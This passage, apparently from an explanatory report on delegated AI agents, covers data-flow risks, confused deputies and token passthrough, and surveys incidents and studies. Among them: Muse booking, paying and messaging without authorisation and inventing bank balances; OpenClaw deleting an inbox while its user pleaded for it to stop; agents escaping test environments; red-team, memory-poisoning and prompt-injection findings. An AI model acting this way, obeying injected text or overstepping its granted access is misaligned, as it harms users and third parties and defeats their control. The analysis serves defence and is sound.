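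In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) use the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that make this theft possible: an agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. A check for these conditions has to cover the whole drawing, because connected agents can meet them together even if no single agent does. In this household, A has private data and reads strangers' mail but can't reach outsiders, while B can reach outsiders but can't open the mailbox. The calendar connects them, so together they meet all three conditions.

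She can use the same sheet of paper to see which agents a stranger's instructions can reach, this time starting wherever outsiders can put text in front of an agent. An email from a stranger reaches A and then B, but no further, because C and D read nothing that A or B writes. The email can't make D send out her bank summary, but it could make A look through sent mail for a summary that D has already sent. A stranger could also reach C through a bank transfer, since payers often write the reference line, and from C the arrows lead to all the other agents.

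Nik Kale, an engineer who works on agent identity, argues in SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) that better identity checks will not solve this, because they establish who is making a request but not whether the user asked for it. He cites a weakness in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The weakness, disclosed in April 2026, allowed injected text to extract data. Microsoft's patch closed that particular route for extracting data. The weakness received an official vulnerability number, which shows that it was real but not that anyone lost data through it.

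Agents can also confuse each other when no outsider is involved. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent, which has permission, to do it. The second agent tends to treat the request as approved, because developers generally do not train models to question whether a person or program has the right to instruct them. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority again at every sensitive action, so that a request from another agent never counts as permission by itself.

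#### Connectors as deputies

A connector can be a confused deputy even if it contains no language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes how this can happen when a connector serves many agents but identifies itself to a service as a single application. A user approves the connector for an agent she trusts, and the service stores her approval. If an attacker later brings his own client to the same connector, the service recognises the application she approved and may not ask her again. One click on a misleading link can then give the attacker's client the access she granted for another agent.

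The guidance requires such a connector to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and to ask the user about each new client before contacting the service. Her consent then applies to a particular agent, as she probably assumed.

At least one connector has had a large failure. In May 2025, a flaw in the MCP connector of Asana, a project management software company, exposed some customers' data to other customers. *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI* (2026), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance, puts the number of affected companies at up to 1,000 and describes the cause as essentially a confused deputy. The exposure is well established, but that diagnosis is CoSAI's; Errico and colleagues describe the flaw only as a bug that exposed data across customers.

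### Passing on an unreduced token

In the household example, the agents pass on data, and each uses its own access token. An agent or connector may also pass on the token itself, which lets the recipient do everything in the account that the token allows.

Suppose that the woman gives an agent a token that lets it read all her mail. The agent needs help to sort her invoices and asks another company's agent:

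1. The first agent sends the second one the task together with the token.
2. The second agent shows the token to the mailbox.
3. The mailbox finds a valid token that covers reading mail, and opens the whole mailbox.
4. The mailbox records a visit by the first agent, the only one that she approved.

The second agent needed only some invoices, but the token gave it access to ten years of the user's correspondence. If it passes the token to a third company, that company gets the same access. The user's record from the consent screen still lists only one application.

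When a connector (an MCP server) accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it to the service behind it, developers call this *token passthrough*. According to the Model Context Protocol, the connector may then be unable to tell its clients apart, and the service's logs may show the wrong source for requests. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. CoSAI calls passing on users' tokens the most common mistake its members see in working MCP systems, though this is practitioners' impression and the group gives no count.

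In an example from *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), a user asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent gives a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days, so the booking agent could make further payments by accident or on purpose. The user's agent also reads his whole calendar, including medical appointments, when it only needed to know which days were free. The example reflects A2A as of July 2025, when the protocol set no strict limit on how long such tokens lasted. Louck and colleagues propose a token that lasts five minutes and covers only the payments the user has approved.

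The current rules for MCP forbid passthrough. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, requires an agent's software to name the service it wants a token for. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If it needs to contact another service, it must obtain a separate token for that service and may not forward the one it received. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an authorisation server issues the token, but the MCP server must still check that the token was meant for it. A user can't see from the outside whether a given connector follows these requirements.

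Agents face a similar choice when they pass work to other agents. According to O'Reilly, each further agent in a chain today either reuses the original token, which gives it too much access, or has no token, which leaves its part in the work unrecorded. Signed grants that allow less access at each step would be a third option, but they are not yet in general use.

If an agent has passed on a token, the drawing should include the recipient as another agent that can read and write everything the token covers. Forbidding passthrough wouldn't close the three routes in the household example, because A, B, C and D all use their own tokens as the services intended. A token controls who can open an account but doesn't control what a reader later does with the contents.

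### Why no provider sees the whole path

Suppose that a buyer replies to one of B's listings and mentions the woman's bank balance. She asks the four providers what happened.

B's provider can tell her that its agent read a calendar entry and posted a listing, but it has never had any connection to her bank. A's provider finds that its agent read a sent message and wrote a reminder. D's provider finds that its agent emailed a document from the folder to her accountant, as instructed. C's provider finds that its agent wrote a summary into her own folder and sent nothing. All four answers are true, but none covers both the bank and the marketplace.

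The services can sometimes trace a little more. If one company runs her mailbox, calendar and folder, it may have a record of the middle of the path, but not of the bank account where the path begins. It also can't tell that the words in a calendar entry came from a particular email, because A's provider copied them on its own computers. Errico and colleagues make the same point about users who connect several MCP servers, where nobody validates or traces how data moves from one server to another.

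The woman is therefore the only person who knows about all four agents, so she has to make the drawing. A company is better placed if it knows of all its agents, but O'Reilly claims that most teams that run several agents together have never documented which agent calls which, and with what permissions. The article cites no survey to support this, and its writer is developing a protocol for the problem. The advice to start by drawing the connections is sound whether or not the claim is true.

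#### Three tiers of governance

How much anyone can do about a path depends on who governs the agents along it. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by their shared rules, and the tiers differ in who can put controls in place.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why one agent's owner might trust another agent | Who can put controls in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
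| Federated | Several organisations, under rules they all accept | The shared framework vouches for its members | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open | Each organisation governs only its own | It has verified the other agent, or there is no trust | Each organisation for its own agents; anything wider takes voluntary cooperation |

An insurer whose own agents pass a claim to one another is in the singular tier. Sellers whose agents trade on a marketplace under its terms are in the federated tier. An agent that deals with strangers on the web is in the open tier. Reid and colleagues advise treating every other agent in that tier as possibly hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

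A company can change tier without noticing. If it built a customer-service agent to talk to people, it may still believe that it governs every agent in the system after a customer sends her own agent, which the company does not control. It therefore helps to consider each arrow in a drawing of the system separately. A company can usually stop a hand-off between two of its own agents the same day, but may have to negotiate over one that involves a supplier's agent.

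The woman with four agents can revoke any agent's access, much as an organisation could in the singular tier. But she can't inspect how any of them works, and their four providers haven't agreed on common rules.

#### What changes between organisations

Reid and colleagues single out two difficulties that arise when agents from different organisations interact. The first is opacity, meaning that neither organisation can inspect the other's agent, its settings or its current state. The second is that each organisation keeps its own logs and identity records, which can't be combined unless somebody has built a shared system for them. A company can therefore monitor its own agents perfectly and still miss a pattern they are part of.

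The second difficulty is that once another organisation has received a commitment or data, the organisation that sent it can't take it back on its own. It has to ask the other organisation to cooperate, use a dispute procedure in a contract or take legal action, all of which are much slower than the agents.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented purchase of server hardware. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. If the mistake had stayed within the company, someone could have cancelled the order. But the seller's agent has accepted it, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

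The steps on the path from the woman's bank to the marketplace differ in the same way. She can delete the summary in the folder and the reminder in the calendar, since both are in her own accounts. She can't delete the copy that D emailed to her accountant, though she presumably trusts him with it. She can take down B's listing but can't make buyers forget what they have read.

### One agent with everything, or several with little

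Giving all the work to one provider's agent would remove the hand-offs between agents, but it would make the household above less safe. A single agent with the combined permissions of A, B, C and D could read the mail and the bank data, post on the marketplace and send email. All four routes would be open, including the one from the mailbox to email, which the separate agents didn't have. With no hand-offs to cut, she could close a route only by taking one of the jobs away from the agent.

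A malicious email could also direct the all-purpose agent to fetch her bank data and send it out straight away. With the four separate agents, the same email reaches only A and B, and can expose bank figures only if D has already emailed some. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects one all-purpose agent to her email, her company's data warehouse, its customer-support system and two project trackers. An attacker who plants a malicious instruction in any of the five can then take data from all of them.

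Separate agents contain damage best when the channels between them are also narrow. If the calendar showed B only which hours were free, as Louck and colleagues suggest for their booking agent, A's text would never reach B. This would close both routes to the marketplace, and B could still arrange its pickups. Reid and colleagues likewise list fewer tools and permissions among the ways to limit what an attacker can do with a compromised agent.

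In O'Reilly's example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank, so anyone who takes over the bookkeeping agent gets no bank credentials and can't read the account.

Splitting up the permissions protects the credentials and the account data, but it doesn't stop a false payment request sent through the proper channel. The banking agent verifies only that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper, so if a forged invoice misleads the bookkeeping agent into sending a false request, the banking agent becomes a confused deputy. To stop the payment, the banking agent or the bank would also have to check the request against something the bookkeeping agent can't alter, such as the payer's own list of approved suppliers.

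Using several providers also has drawbacks that using one does not. More companies hold copies of her data, and each needs its own credentials. A single provider can keep one log of everything its agent did and stop all of it at once, but if she disconnects A, B can still read the entries A left in her calendar. The advantage of separate agents therefore depends on how she connects them. Four agents that all read and write one folder open every route that the all-purpose agent does, and leave her with four companies to question afterwards. This comparison is based on what the permissions allow and doesn't establish which arrangement has caused users more problems in practice.

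Agents with different names may also fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues expect that agents from different organisations will often run on the same few commercial models, and point out that one organisation can't find out which models another uses unless an agreement requires disclosure. Even different models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The evaluation used test questions and didn't directly measure whether two models would follow the same malicious instruction, but it is a reason not to rely on a second agent to notice what the first one missed. Something similar happened in the AI Village, where agents running on different companies' models searched for the same nonexistent list.

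## Judging the harm that could follow

An agent that exceeds its authority can do minor harm, such as booking a haircut on the wrong day, or serious harm, such as sending a family's bank details to a stranger. To judge the risk, a user needs to know which kinds of harm her agents could do with their access, and how good the evidence is for each.

Three labels distinguish the kinds of evidence. *Harm to a user* means that somebody lost money, data or safety in ordinary use. *Failure in testing* means that an agent did something wrong while its developer's staff or a researcher was testing it. *Plausible case not yet seen* means that the agents' permissions allow a harm that no public report seems to have documented.

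Much of the evidence on Muse comes from Meta employees who tried it on their personal accounts, sometimes with their own money. It is safest to treat their cases as failures in testing, even when the loss was real.

### Lost money

An agent that can pay for things may pay too much, buy the wrong thing or pay the wrong person. Often the agent's settings let it go further than the user intended. For example, a user asks for an insurance quote, the agent has her card details, and nothing makes it stop before it buys a policy. The insurer and the bank see an ordinary purchase and have no reason to question it.

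The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Reuters read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse after its launch. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) reports that one employee said Muse had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, which would add up to an extra $8,256 over a year. Muse also made up prices for products that employees then bought, which cost them money, and told others about purchases that had never happened.

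Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". Meta also said that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public to test unreleased features, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*. The posts show that Muse can spend money its user did not mean to spend, but many of them came from a group that exists to collect faults, so they can't show how often it makes such mistakes.

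An agent can also cost its user money by doing nothing. In earlier posts, from the week of the launch, an employee had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. Anyone relying on it would have learned of the failure when the tickets were gone. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes. But another post was positive, from an employee who found Muse so useful for travel arrangements that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon.

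### Commitments in the user's name

When an agent writes from the user's account, the recipient assumes she has agreed to what it says. A seller or a landlord can't tell that she only wanted to ask about a price. This can harm her even without a payment, because she has to keep a promise she didn't make or disappoint somebody who relied on it.

One Meta employee reported that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This happened during testing, but the host was real and may have turned other guests away. In the closest case from ordinary use, Muse accepted a buyer's offer that Matt Robb had expected to approve himself. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

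Muse offered to write to a seller for another employee about collecting a coffee table, but he wasn't buying one. When he questioned this, Muse answered that it had used details of a pickup that didn't seem to be his. If he had said yes without thinking, a stranger would have received a message from him about somebody else's table, or one that didn't exist.

The agent's provider may also let somebody else speak for the user. In September 2026, Meta tested having human contractors place some of the phone calls that employees asked Muse to make, as The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports. One employee had asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill, and saw in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. He had authorised an agent to call the company, but a person in a call centre learned about his bill and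 represented him without his authorisation.

A Meta vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosures was "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for the time being. The feature was appealing, she said, because some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent. Meta has since said it will release the feature only with proper disclosures.

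### Exposed private data

Private data can leak when an agent discloses something it was allowed to read, when it reads something it was not meant to, or when a fault lets one customer's agent see another customer's data. Most documented cases are of this general kind, though few establish that an outsider read anything.

#### Photographs and bank balances

A Meta employee asked Muse, an AI agent, to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. According to NDTV, the agent got around its safeguards and exposed a person's private iCloud photographs. Other posts described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and decided by September that the agent met its minimum requirements.

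The bank balances are harder to interpret. In November, an employee who used Muse for weather and tide information before fishing trips received a postscript giving the balance of a Capital One account as $2,722.58 and that of a Charles Schwab account as $5,899.57. He had never shared his bank details with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared the balances were somebody else's. Colleagues received unrequested career advice and messages about childcare, often phrased as replies to questions they had never asked.

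Roberts said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. According to Infobae, a member of the Muse team explained in the internal group that Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and that it apparently invented something when it had nothing real to report. The invented messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security, and some included bitcoin balances.

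This explanation is credible but unconfirmed. A balance that is exact to the cent proves little, because a language model produces precise figures as easily as round ones. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. In late September, a member of the same team publicly described a similar report as a temporary glitch that was resolved the same day, and the fishing message arrived weeks later.

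If the balances belonged to somebody, Muse exposed a stranger's finances. If Muse invented them, the employee received false financial information, which could do harm if it concerned a bank he used. He had no way to tell which had happened. The supposed owner of the two accounts would have been even less likely to find out.

#### Asana's connector

In a notice to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana confirmed that the fault in its MCP server could have exposed information from one customer's account to other users of the server.

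A user's permissions still limited which types of data he could reach, such as tasks or projects, but the server didn't reliably check whose data it was. An editor at SANS (2025), a security training organisation, attributed this to incomplete enforcement of access control. A user who asked an agent to summarise overdue tasks might therefore have been shown another company's tasks as well. He might not have noticed, especially if the summary gave no company names.

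The data that could have been accessed included task details, comments, team information and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Asana itself estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

Asana opened the server on 1 May 2025, apparently with the fault already in it. It found the fault 34 days later, on 4 June, and took the server offline. It notified customers 12 days after that, on 16 June. For most of those 12 days, Asana's public status page described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The page first mentioned a bug on 16 June, and the server came back the next day.

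Asana said that no hacker was involved, and UpGuard found no indication that users had viewed other companies' data. The fault occurred in a live product, so it is stronger evidence than a failure in testing, but it does not prove that any user was harmed. Asana asked its customers to look through what they had accessed and delete anything that belonged to another organisation, so a company whose files had leaked had to rely on strangers to delete them.

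#### Several agents acting together

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle support requests. He put a prompt injection into a support ticket. The agent that read the ticket followed the injected instructions and called on two other agents, one that could read customer records and one that could send email. Together they could send data from another person's ticket to an outsider, as AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes.

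In a test on ServiceNow's platform, the researcher Costello produced the kind of open route that the household drawing is meant to find. Nobody has tied this failure to a theft. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, then updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks the only fix is to require a person's approval, and accepts that this would remove much of the convenience.

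An agent can contribute to a leak of data that it can't access itself. An employee at Meta followed an agent's mistaken technical advice, which made a large amount of company and user data available to colleagues who weren't cleared to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to Gizmodo. Limiting the agent's access would not have prevented this, because the employee used their own access.

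### Takeover of other accounts

Most services let a customer who has forgotten her password set a new one with a link or code sent to her email. Somebody who can read her mailbox may therefore be able to get into her shop and social media accounts, even if she never connected an agent to them. Permission to read mail is enough, since the link or code arrives as ordinary text. A token that looks harmless on the consent screen can give access to every account whose password can be reset by email, except those that also require proof from somewhere else, such as her phone.

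An outsider could plausibly use a person's agent to reset her passwords, though there appears to be no public report of this happening. However, thieves have stolen access tokens from an AI product on a large scale, including tokens for email.

#### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software to sales departments. Many firms had connected Drift to their Salesforce customer databases. In August 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that a thief had used stolen Drift tokens to enter those databases and export large volumes of data. The thefts ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August.

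Google's researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected by the Salesloft Drift theft, according to The Hacker News (2025). They judged that the thief mainly wanted to harvest credentials, ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* reports. A customer database can contain passwords and keys that staff pasted into records, so a thief with one token can get into accounts that the token doesn't cover.

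The campaign then spread to tokens for Drift's other connections, including email, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025). This is the closest documented case to the danger that a thief could use stolen email access to reset passwords, though it doesn't show that the thief reset any.

The theft did well-documented harm to firms that used an AI integration. The tokens worked for whoever held them, so the thief didn't need to mislead Drift's language model. A customer who had watched the agent closely and found nothing wrong with its behaviour could still have lost data.

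Wiz (2025), a cloud security company, reports that Google cancelled the affected tokens and switched off Drift's link to Workspace, Google's mail and office suite, and that Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled their tokens too. Wiz also passed on advice to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, which a firm could do only if it knew which applications were connected.

A service's own AI can also let people take over accounts. In May 2026, a flaw in Meta's chatbot let people hijack several Instagram accounts, as Rollet (2026) reported for Business Insider. The owners had not delegated anything to the chatbot, so checking their own agents' permissions would not have protected them.

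### Deleted or altered records

A user who wants an agent to tidy her inbox may have to give it permission to move and delete messages. It is unclear from "tidy" what she wants to keep, and an agent can delete far more in a minute than a person would.

The best-known victim is Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Gizmodo reports that she gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her inbox and it deleted all of her emails, even as she pleaded with it to stop. Gizmodo mentions the episode only in passing, so "all" may be an exaggeration. The episode still counts as harm to a user because the inbox was her real one.

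Her pleas may have failed because an agent receives an instruction to stop as more text, which its model may or may not follow. Once the mailbox stops accepting the agent's credential, the agent can't delete anything more there, whatever its model does. Anyone who gives an agent permission to delete should therefore know beforehand where to withdraw it. According to NDTV, Muse is modelled on OpenClaw, but this alone doesn't show that it would fail in the same way.

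An altered record can do more damage than a deleted one because the change is harder to notice. If an agent changes a figure in a spreadsheet of household bills, the file still looks normal, and other agents may copy the wrong figure into payments and letters. A serious loss of this kind, caused by an agent acting with a user's permission, is plausible but has not yet been seen, though it might also be the harm that people are least likely to detect and report.

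### Physical danger

Information is physically dangerous if it lets the wrong person learn where somebody lives or when a home is empty. An agent selling items for a user needs both facts to arrange a collection, and an abusive former partner could pose as a buyer to get them.

Robb's buyer came to his building less than 24 hours after the experiment began, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. The harm to Robb was the disclosure of his address. Nobody was hurt, and an injury is plausible but has not yet been seen.

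Meta also designed Muse to connect to health and smart home apps. An agent that controls a door lock or heating could endanger somebody without disclosing any information, for example by unlocking the door for a delivery and not locking it again. The permission to open a door might look much like the permission to dim a lamp if the app puts both under "manage devices".

### Harm to people who never used an agent

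The people whose letters, photographs and plans are in a user's accounts have no setting to refuse an agent access, and they will usually not find out that an agent has read what they sent.

#### The Signal messages

A Meta employee was surprised when Muse, on her personal phone, reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The employee wrote that she had "definitely" not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague had found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications.

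Reuters asked staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to help it repeat what she had seen. The testers told Muse to read Signal messages on several devices:

- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the notifications.
- On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots together with tools that Apple built to help people with disabilities.
- On an iPhone, the system blocked the request.

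In the two successful tests, Muse bypassed Meta's connector tool and relied on permissions from its initial setup. International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse didn't break Signal's encryption, because the messages were already readable on the device. The testers asked Muse to access the messages, whereas the employee had not, so the experiment confirms that Muse had access but doesn't show how often it uses that access unasked. Roberts said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

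The employee's sister had chosen an encrypted service and had presumably expected that only one person would read her message. She had no say in how the recipient's phone was set up. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to agents, and wants Apple and Google to enforce this. That would protect people like the sister without relying on their friends to choose the right settings.

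In mid-November, Apple restricted the route Muse had used on Macs. International Business Times UK reports that permissions already granted stay in force, so a Mac user who set up Muse earlier should check them. Google said it was considering changes to give people more control.

#### Messages and shared chats

Jason Aten's complaint involves far more messages. According to Infobae, he says Muse synced 187,000 lines of them from his Mac while Full Disk Access was off. If he is right about the setting, Meta's explanation that a user has to turn it on first can't be correct for his computer. Either way, many of those lines presumably came from other people.

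Shared chats can also contain other people's records. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that researchers found thousands of shared AI chats in public internet records in October 2026, and that Muse stopped offering a sharing feature. The chats included data on employees' absences and a job candidate's confidential preparation for a search. The absent employees probably hadn't shared those chats themselves. This exposure happened outside any test, but the discovery doesn't show that anybody used the information against them.

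### Agents that leave their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents unexpectedly hacked other companies. WorkOS, which sells login software, traced an intrusion into one of its internal tools to a security researcher's agent that had escaped its test environment (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026).

These agents entered systems without permission. They had no grant of access that someone could misread and no token that a customer could withdraw, and whoever ran the test was responsible for containing them. A user's personal agent normally starts with valid access to her accounts and can harm her without breaking into anything. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a delegated agent exceeds its authority, though they suggest that a developer's restrictions on an agent can fail.

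### Ranking the harms

Someone with several agents can't guard against every harm at once, so she needs to know which would be worst. One way is to take the worst realistic mistake that each agent could make and estimate four numbers:

1. *Size:* how much damage one such mistake does to one person. For private data, she can ask what that person would pay to undo the disclosure.
2. *Speed of discovery:* how many times the mistake happens before somebody notices.
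3. *Number of people:* how many people suffer the damage, including those who never used the agent.
4. *Reversibility:* what share of the damage remains after everyone has done what they can to repair it.

Multiplying the four gives a rough figure for the lasting harm. Suppose the woman with the broken boiler is considering three agents. The first shops for her, the second reads her mail and can pass text to other agents, and the third files her documents and can delete them. The numbers below are illustrative.

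| | Shopping agent | Mail agent | Filing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic mistake | Orders the wrong item every week | Her correspondence reaches an outsider | Deletes a folder of business accounts |
| Damage to one person each time | £60 | £200 | £3,000 |
| Times before somebody notices | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| People affected | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Share that nobody can undo | 25% | 100% | 5% |
| Lasting harm | £60 | £8,000 | £150 |

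The mail agent could do by far the most harm, although it can't spend or delete anything. Its mistake affects 40 people who wrote to the user, and nobody can undo it. The shopping agent ranks last, even though it is the only one with her card details, because she checks her statement monthly and shops refund most wrong orders.

Even for a mistake that happens only once, such as the filing agent's, the lasting harm can depend on when she notices it. The 5% share applies if she looks for the folder while the deleted files are still in the service's bin. If she doesn't look until the end of the tax year, the bin may be empty, in which case the share rises to 100% and the lasting harm to £3,000.

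She should also change the numbers she is least sure of and see whether the agents stay in the same order. The £200 is little more than a guess about how other people value their privacy. At £20, the mail agent's figure falls to £800, still above the filing agent's £150 but well below £3,000. The order of the two agents then depends on how soon she would miss the folder, which she can judge better than how much a friend values the privacy of a letter.

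When agents can pass data to each other, as in the household with four agents, she should estimate the harm for the whole route.

A user should judge physical danger separately from harms measured in money, because if she put a price on an injury, enough small losses could outrank it. If an agent can open her front door or tell strangers where she lives, she should deal with that first, however large the other estimated losses are.

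## Estimating how often agents act for the wrong party

To judge a risk, a user also needs to know how often her agent would act for somebody who has no authority over it, such as a person who asks it to do something or the writer of a text it reads. Researchers and developers have reported rates from 0% to above 90%. Nearly all of these rates come from tests, and they vary because both the models and the tests differ.

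### Strangers who simply ask

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, a place in a group chat and its own cloud machine, where it could run almost any command. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Other people could write to the agent but had no authority over it.

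These non-owners asked the agents to list and move files, run commands and hand over emails. The agents carried out most of the requests, even when they had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. In one case, a researcher pressed an agent for help with a supposedly urgent problem, and it sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. He then asked for the contents, and the agent sent him the text of nine unrelated emails.

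Another agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included. The researchers had invented the owner and planted the details. The agent seems to have reacted more to the wording of the request than to what its answer would reveal.

The agents also refused many requests. One rejected disguised instructions, instructions inside an image and fake system messages, and kept refusing through more than 14 variations. Agents declined to forge a sender's address and to alter stored emails. Two turned away a researcher who claimed by email to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked his story by asking the chat account he said was stolen, so the check would have failed if the theft had been real.

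None of this gives a failure rate. The 124 emails were rows in a file that one agent sent to one person, so they count as one failure. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and they say they did not try to estimate rates. They also did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the total number of attempts is unknown. Several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one found a way.

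The same request could have different results. When a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other moved it. The researchers would have had to repeat each request many times to measure a rate.

### False memories

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) counted successes and failures in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a July study of agents with long-term memory. These agents save notes on what they read and consult them in later tasks. An attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation that contains a false statement. If the agent saves the statement, it can affect a task days later. For example, when the user asks the agent to write to a colleague, the agent might send the message to the attacker instead.

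The study combined 16 such scenarios with five memory designs and four models, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,600 runs. On average, the agents stored the planted text about 98% of the time, and it then changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Even with the most resistant combination of memory design and model, it changed their behaviour 28% of the time.

For comparison, Torres and colleagues tried a conventional prompt injection from a public benchmark. It almost always failed against three of the five designs. A filter trained to catch injections caught none of the planted texts. A general-purpose model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the texts written as commands, but only 6% of those written as polite statements of fact. An agent could therefore do very well on a standard injection test and still be easy to mislead through its memory.

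The 1,600 runs repeat only 16 scenarios, all set in a simulated working week, so the percentages are less general than the number of runs suggests. The researchers adapted designs from the research literature and ran them on models they could afford, such as GPT-5.4-mini, but did not test Muse or Dots. Their own screening system cut the average success rate to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on the fourth, but the attackers in those tests did not know about the screening and did not try to get around it.

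### 506 attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents write the posts. *Lessons from Moltbook*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks there in 72 hours. Unlike the laboratory figures, this one covers hostile text that agents could come across in public.

Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, collected 19,802 posts from Moltbook, a little under half of those on the platform. In their report, *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, dated 31 January 2026, they judged that 506 of these posts, or 2.6%, contained instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them. One account wrote 60 of the 506, nearly all of them copies of one post that asked for upvotes and followers.

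The report counts attempted injections. It warns that an agent could follow the instructions in such a post if it processed the post carelessly, but it doesn't identify any agent that did. Yet the summary that Simula published with it describes manipulation between agents as "both effective and scalable". The count may support "scalable", but it doesn't show that the attempts were effective. The methods section also doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a post was an injection.

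That rule could matter a great deal. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a later self-published analysis of 137,014 Moltbook items, put the share at 10.07%, about four times the earlier figure. Attempts may have become more common, or the later analysis may have used a broader definition. It is also unclear who made the attempts, because Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people were manipulating the bots too.

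Both counts suggest that hostile text is common on a platform where anyone can post for agents to read. A private mailbox has different senders and usually a spam filter, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how common hostile text is in the emails that a user's agent reads.

### Whether anyone can prevent it completely

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argued that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The argument has four premises:

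1. Whether the agent should pay depends on a fact about the world, namely whether the department head really approved the refund.
2. The agent cannot verify every such fact. Here it has only the email's word for it.
3. An attacker can make the same claim falsely, so that a forged request looks exactly like a genuine one.
4. The agent decides on the basis of what it can see, so it is equally likely to pay in both cases.

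If that likelihood is *p*, the agent pays a forged request with probability *p* and blocks a genuine one with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that pays 10% of these requests pays 10% of the forgeries and turns away 90% of the people who are owed a refund. Training can make the agent more cautious or more helpful, but as long as forged and genuine requests look identical, lowering one error rate raises the other.

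The proof is short and correct, but it covers only cases in which the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that every deployment has such cases, and that better verification can remove them. For example, premise 2 fails if the agent can ask the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also predict that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents work more independently, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

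#### Their experiments

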